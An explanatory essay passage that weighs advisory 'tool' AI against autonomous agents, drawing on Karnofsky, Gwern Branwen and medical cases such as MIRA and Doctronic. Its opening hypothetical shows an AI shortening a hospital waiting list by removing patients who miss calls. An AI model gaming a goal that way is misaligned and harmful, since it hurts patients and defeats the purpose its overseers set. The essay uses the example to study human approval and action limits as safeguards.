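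When people keep the final decision, they can refuse a bad plan that results from a mistake in the goal. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the AI finds that the quickest way is to remove patients who don't answer the phone. If the AI only advises, a manager can see the problem before any patients are removed.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people wouldn't keep AI in an advisory role for long. In a fast business such as trading, a company that insisted on human approval would lose to one that let its AI act without it. Branwen also argued that agents become more capable, because a system that can choose what information to gather and what to calculate learns more than one that only processes what people give it.

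Medicine offers some support for both points. MIRA chose its own tests, and the extra information may have helped it beat the physicians. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz expects that handing routine tasks to AI could let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A clinic that still paid a doctor to approve each prescription renewal would find it hard to compete on price.

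However, Branwen's argument about where competition will lead doesn't show that the result is safe. Competition is also weaker where the law controls who may act. Doctronic could start only because Utah agreed to waive some of its rules, and the state can withdraw that permission at any time.

Karnofsky's proposal works only if people can recognize a bad plan. Professionals often follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence to reject it, and a plan will be harder to judge if the AI understands the problem much better than they do. In that situation, limiting what the AI can do may be safer than having people approve each action. Doctronic's AI can't start a patient on a new drug, so nobody has to notice that the drug would be a mistake. Such limits are much harder to write for an agent like MIRA, which is useful because it can choose among tens of thousands of actions.
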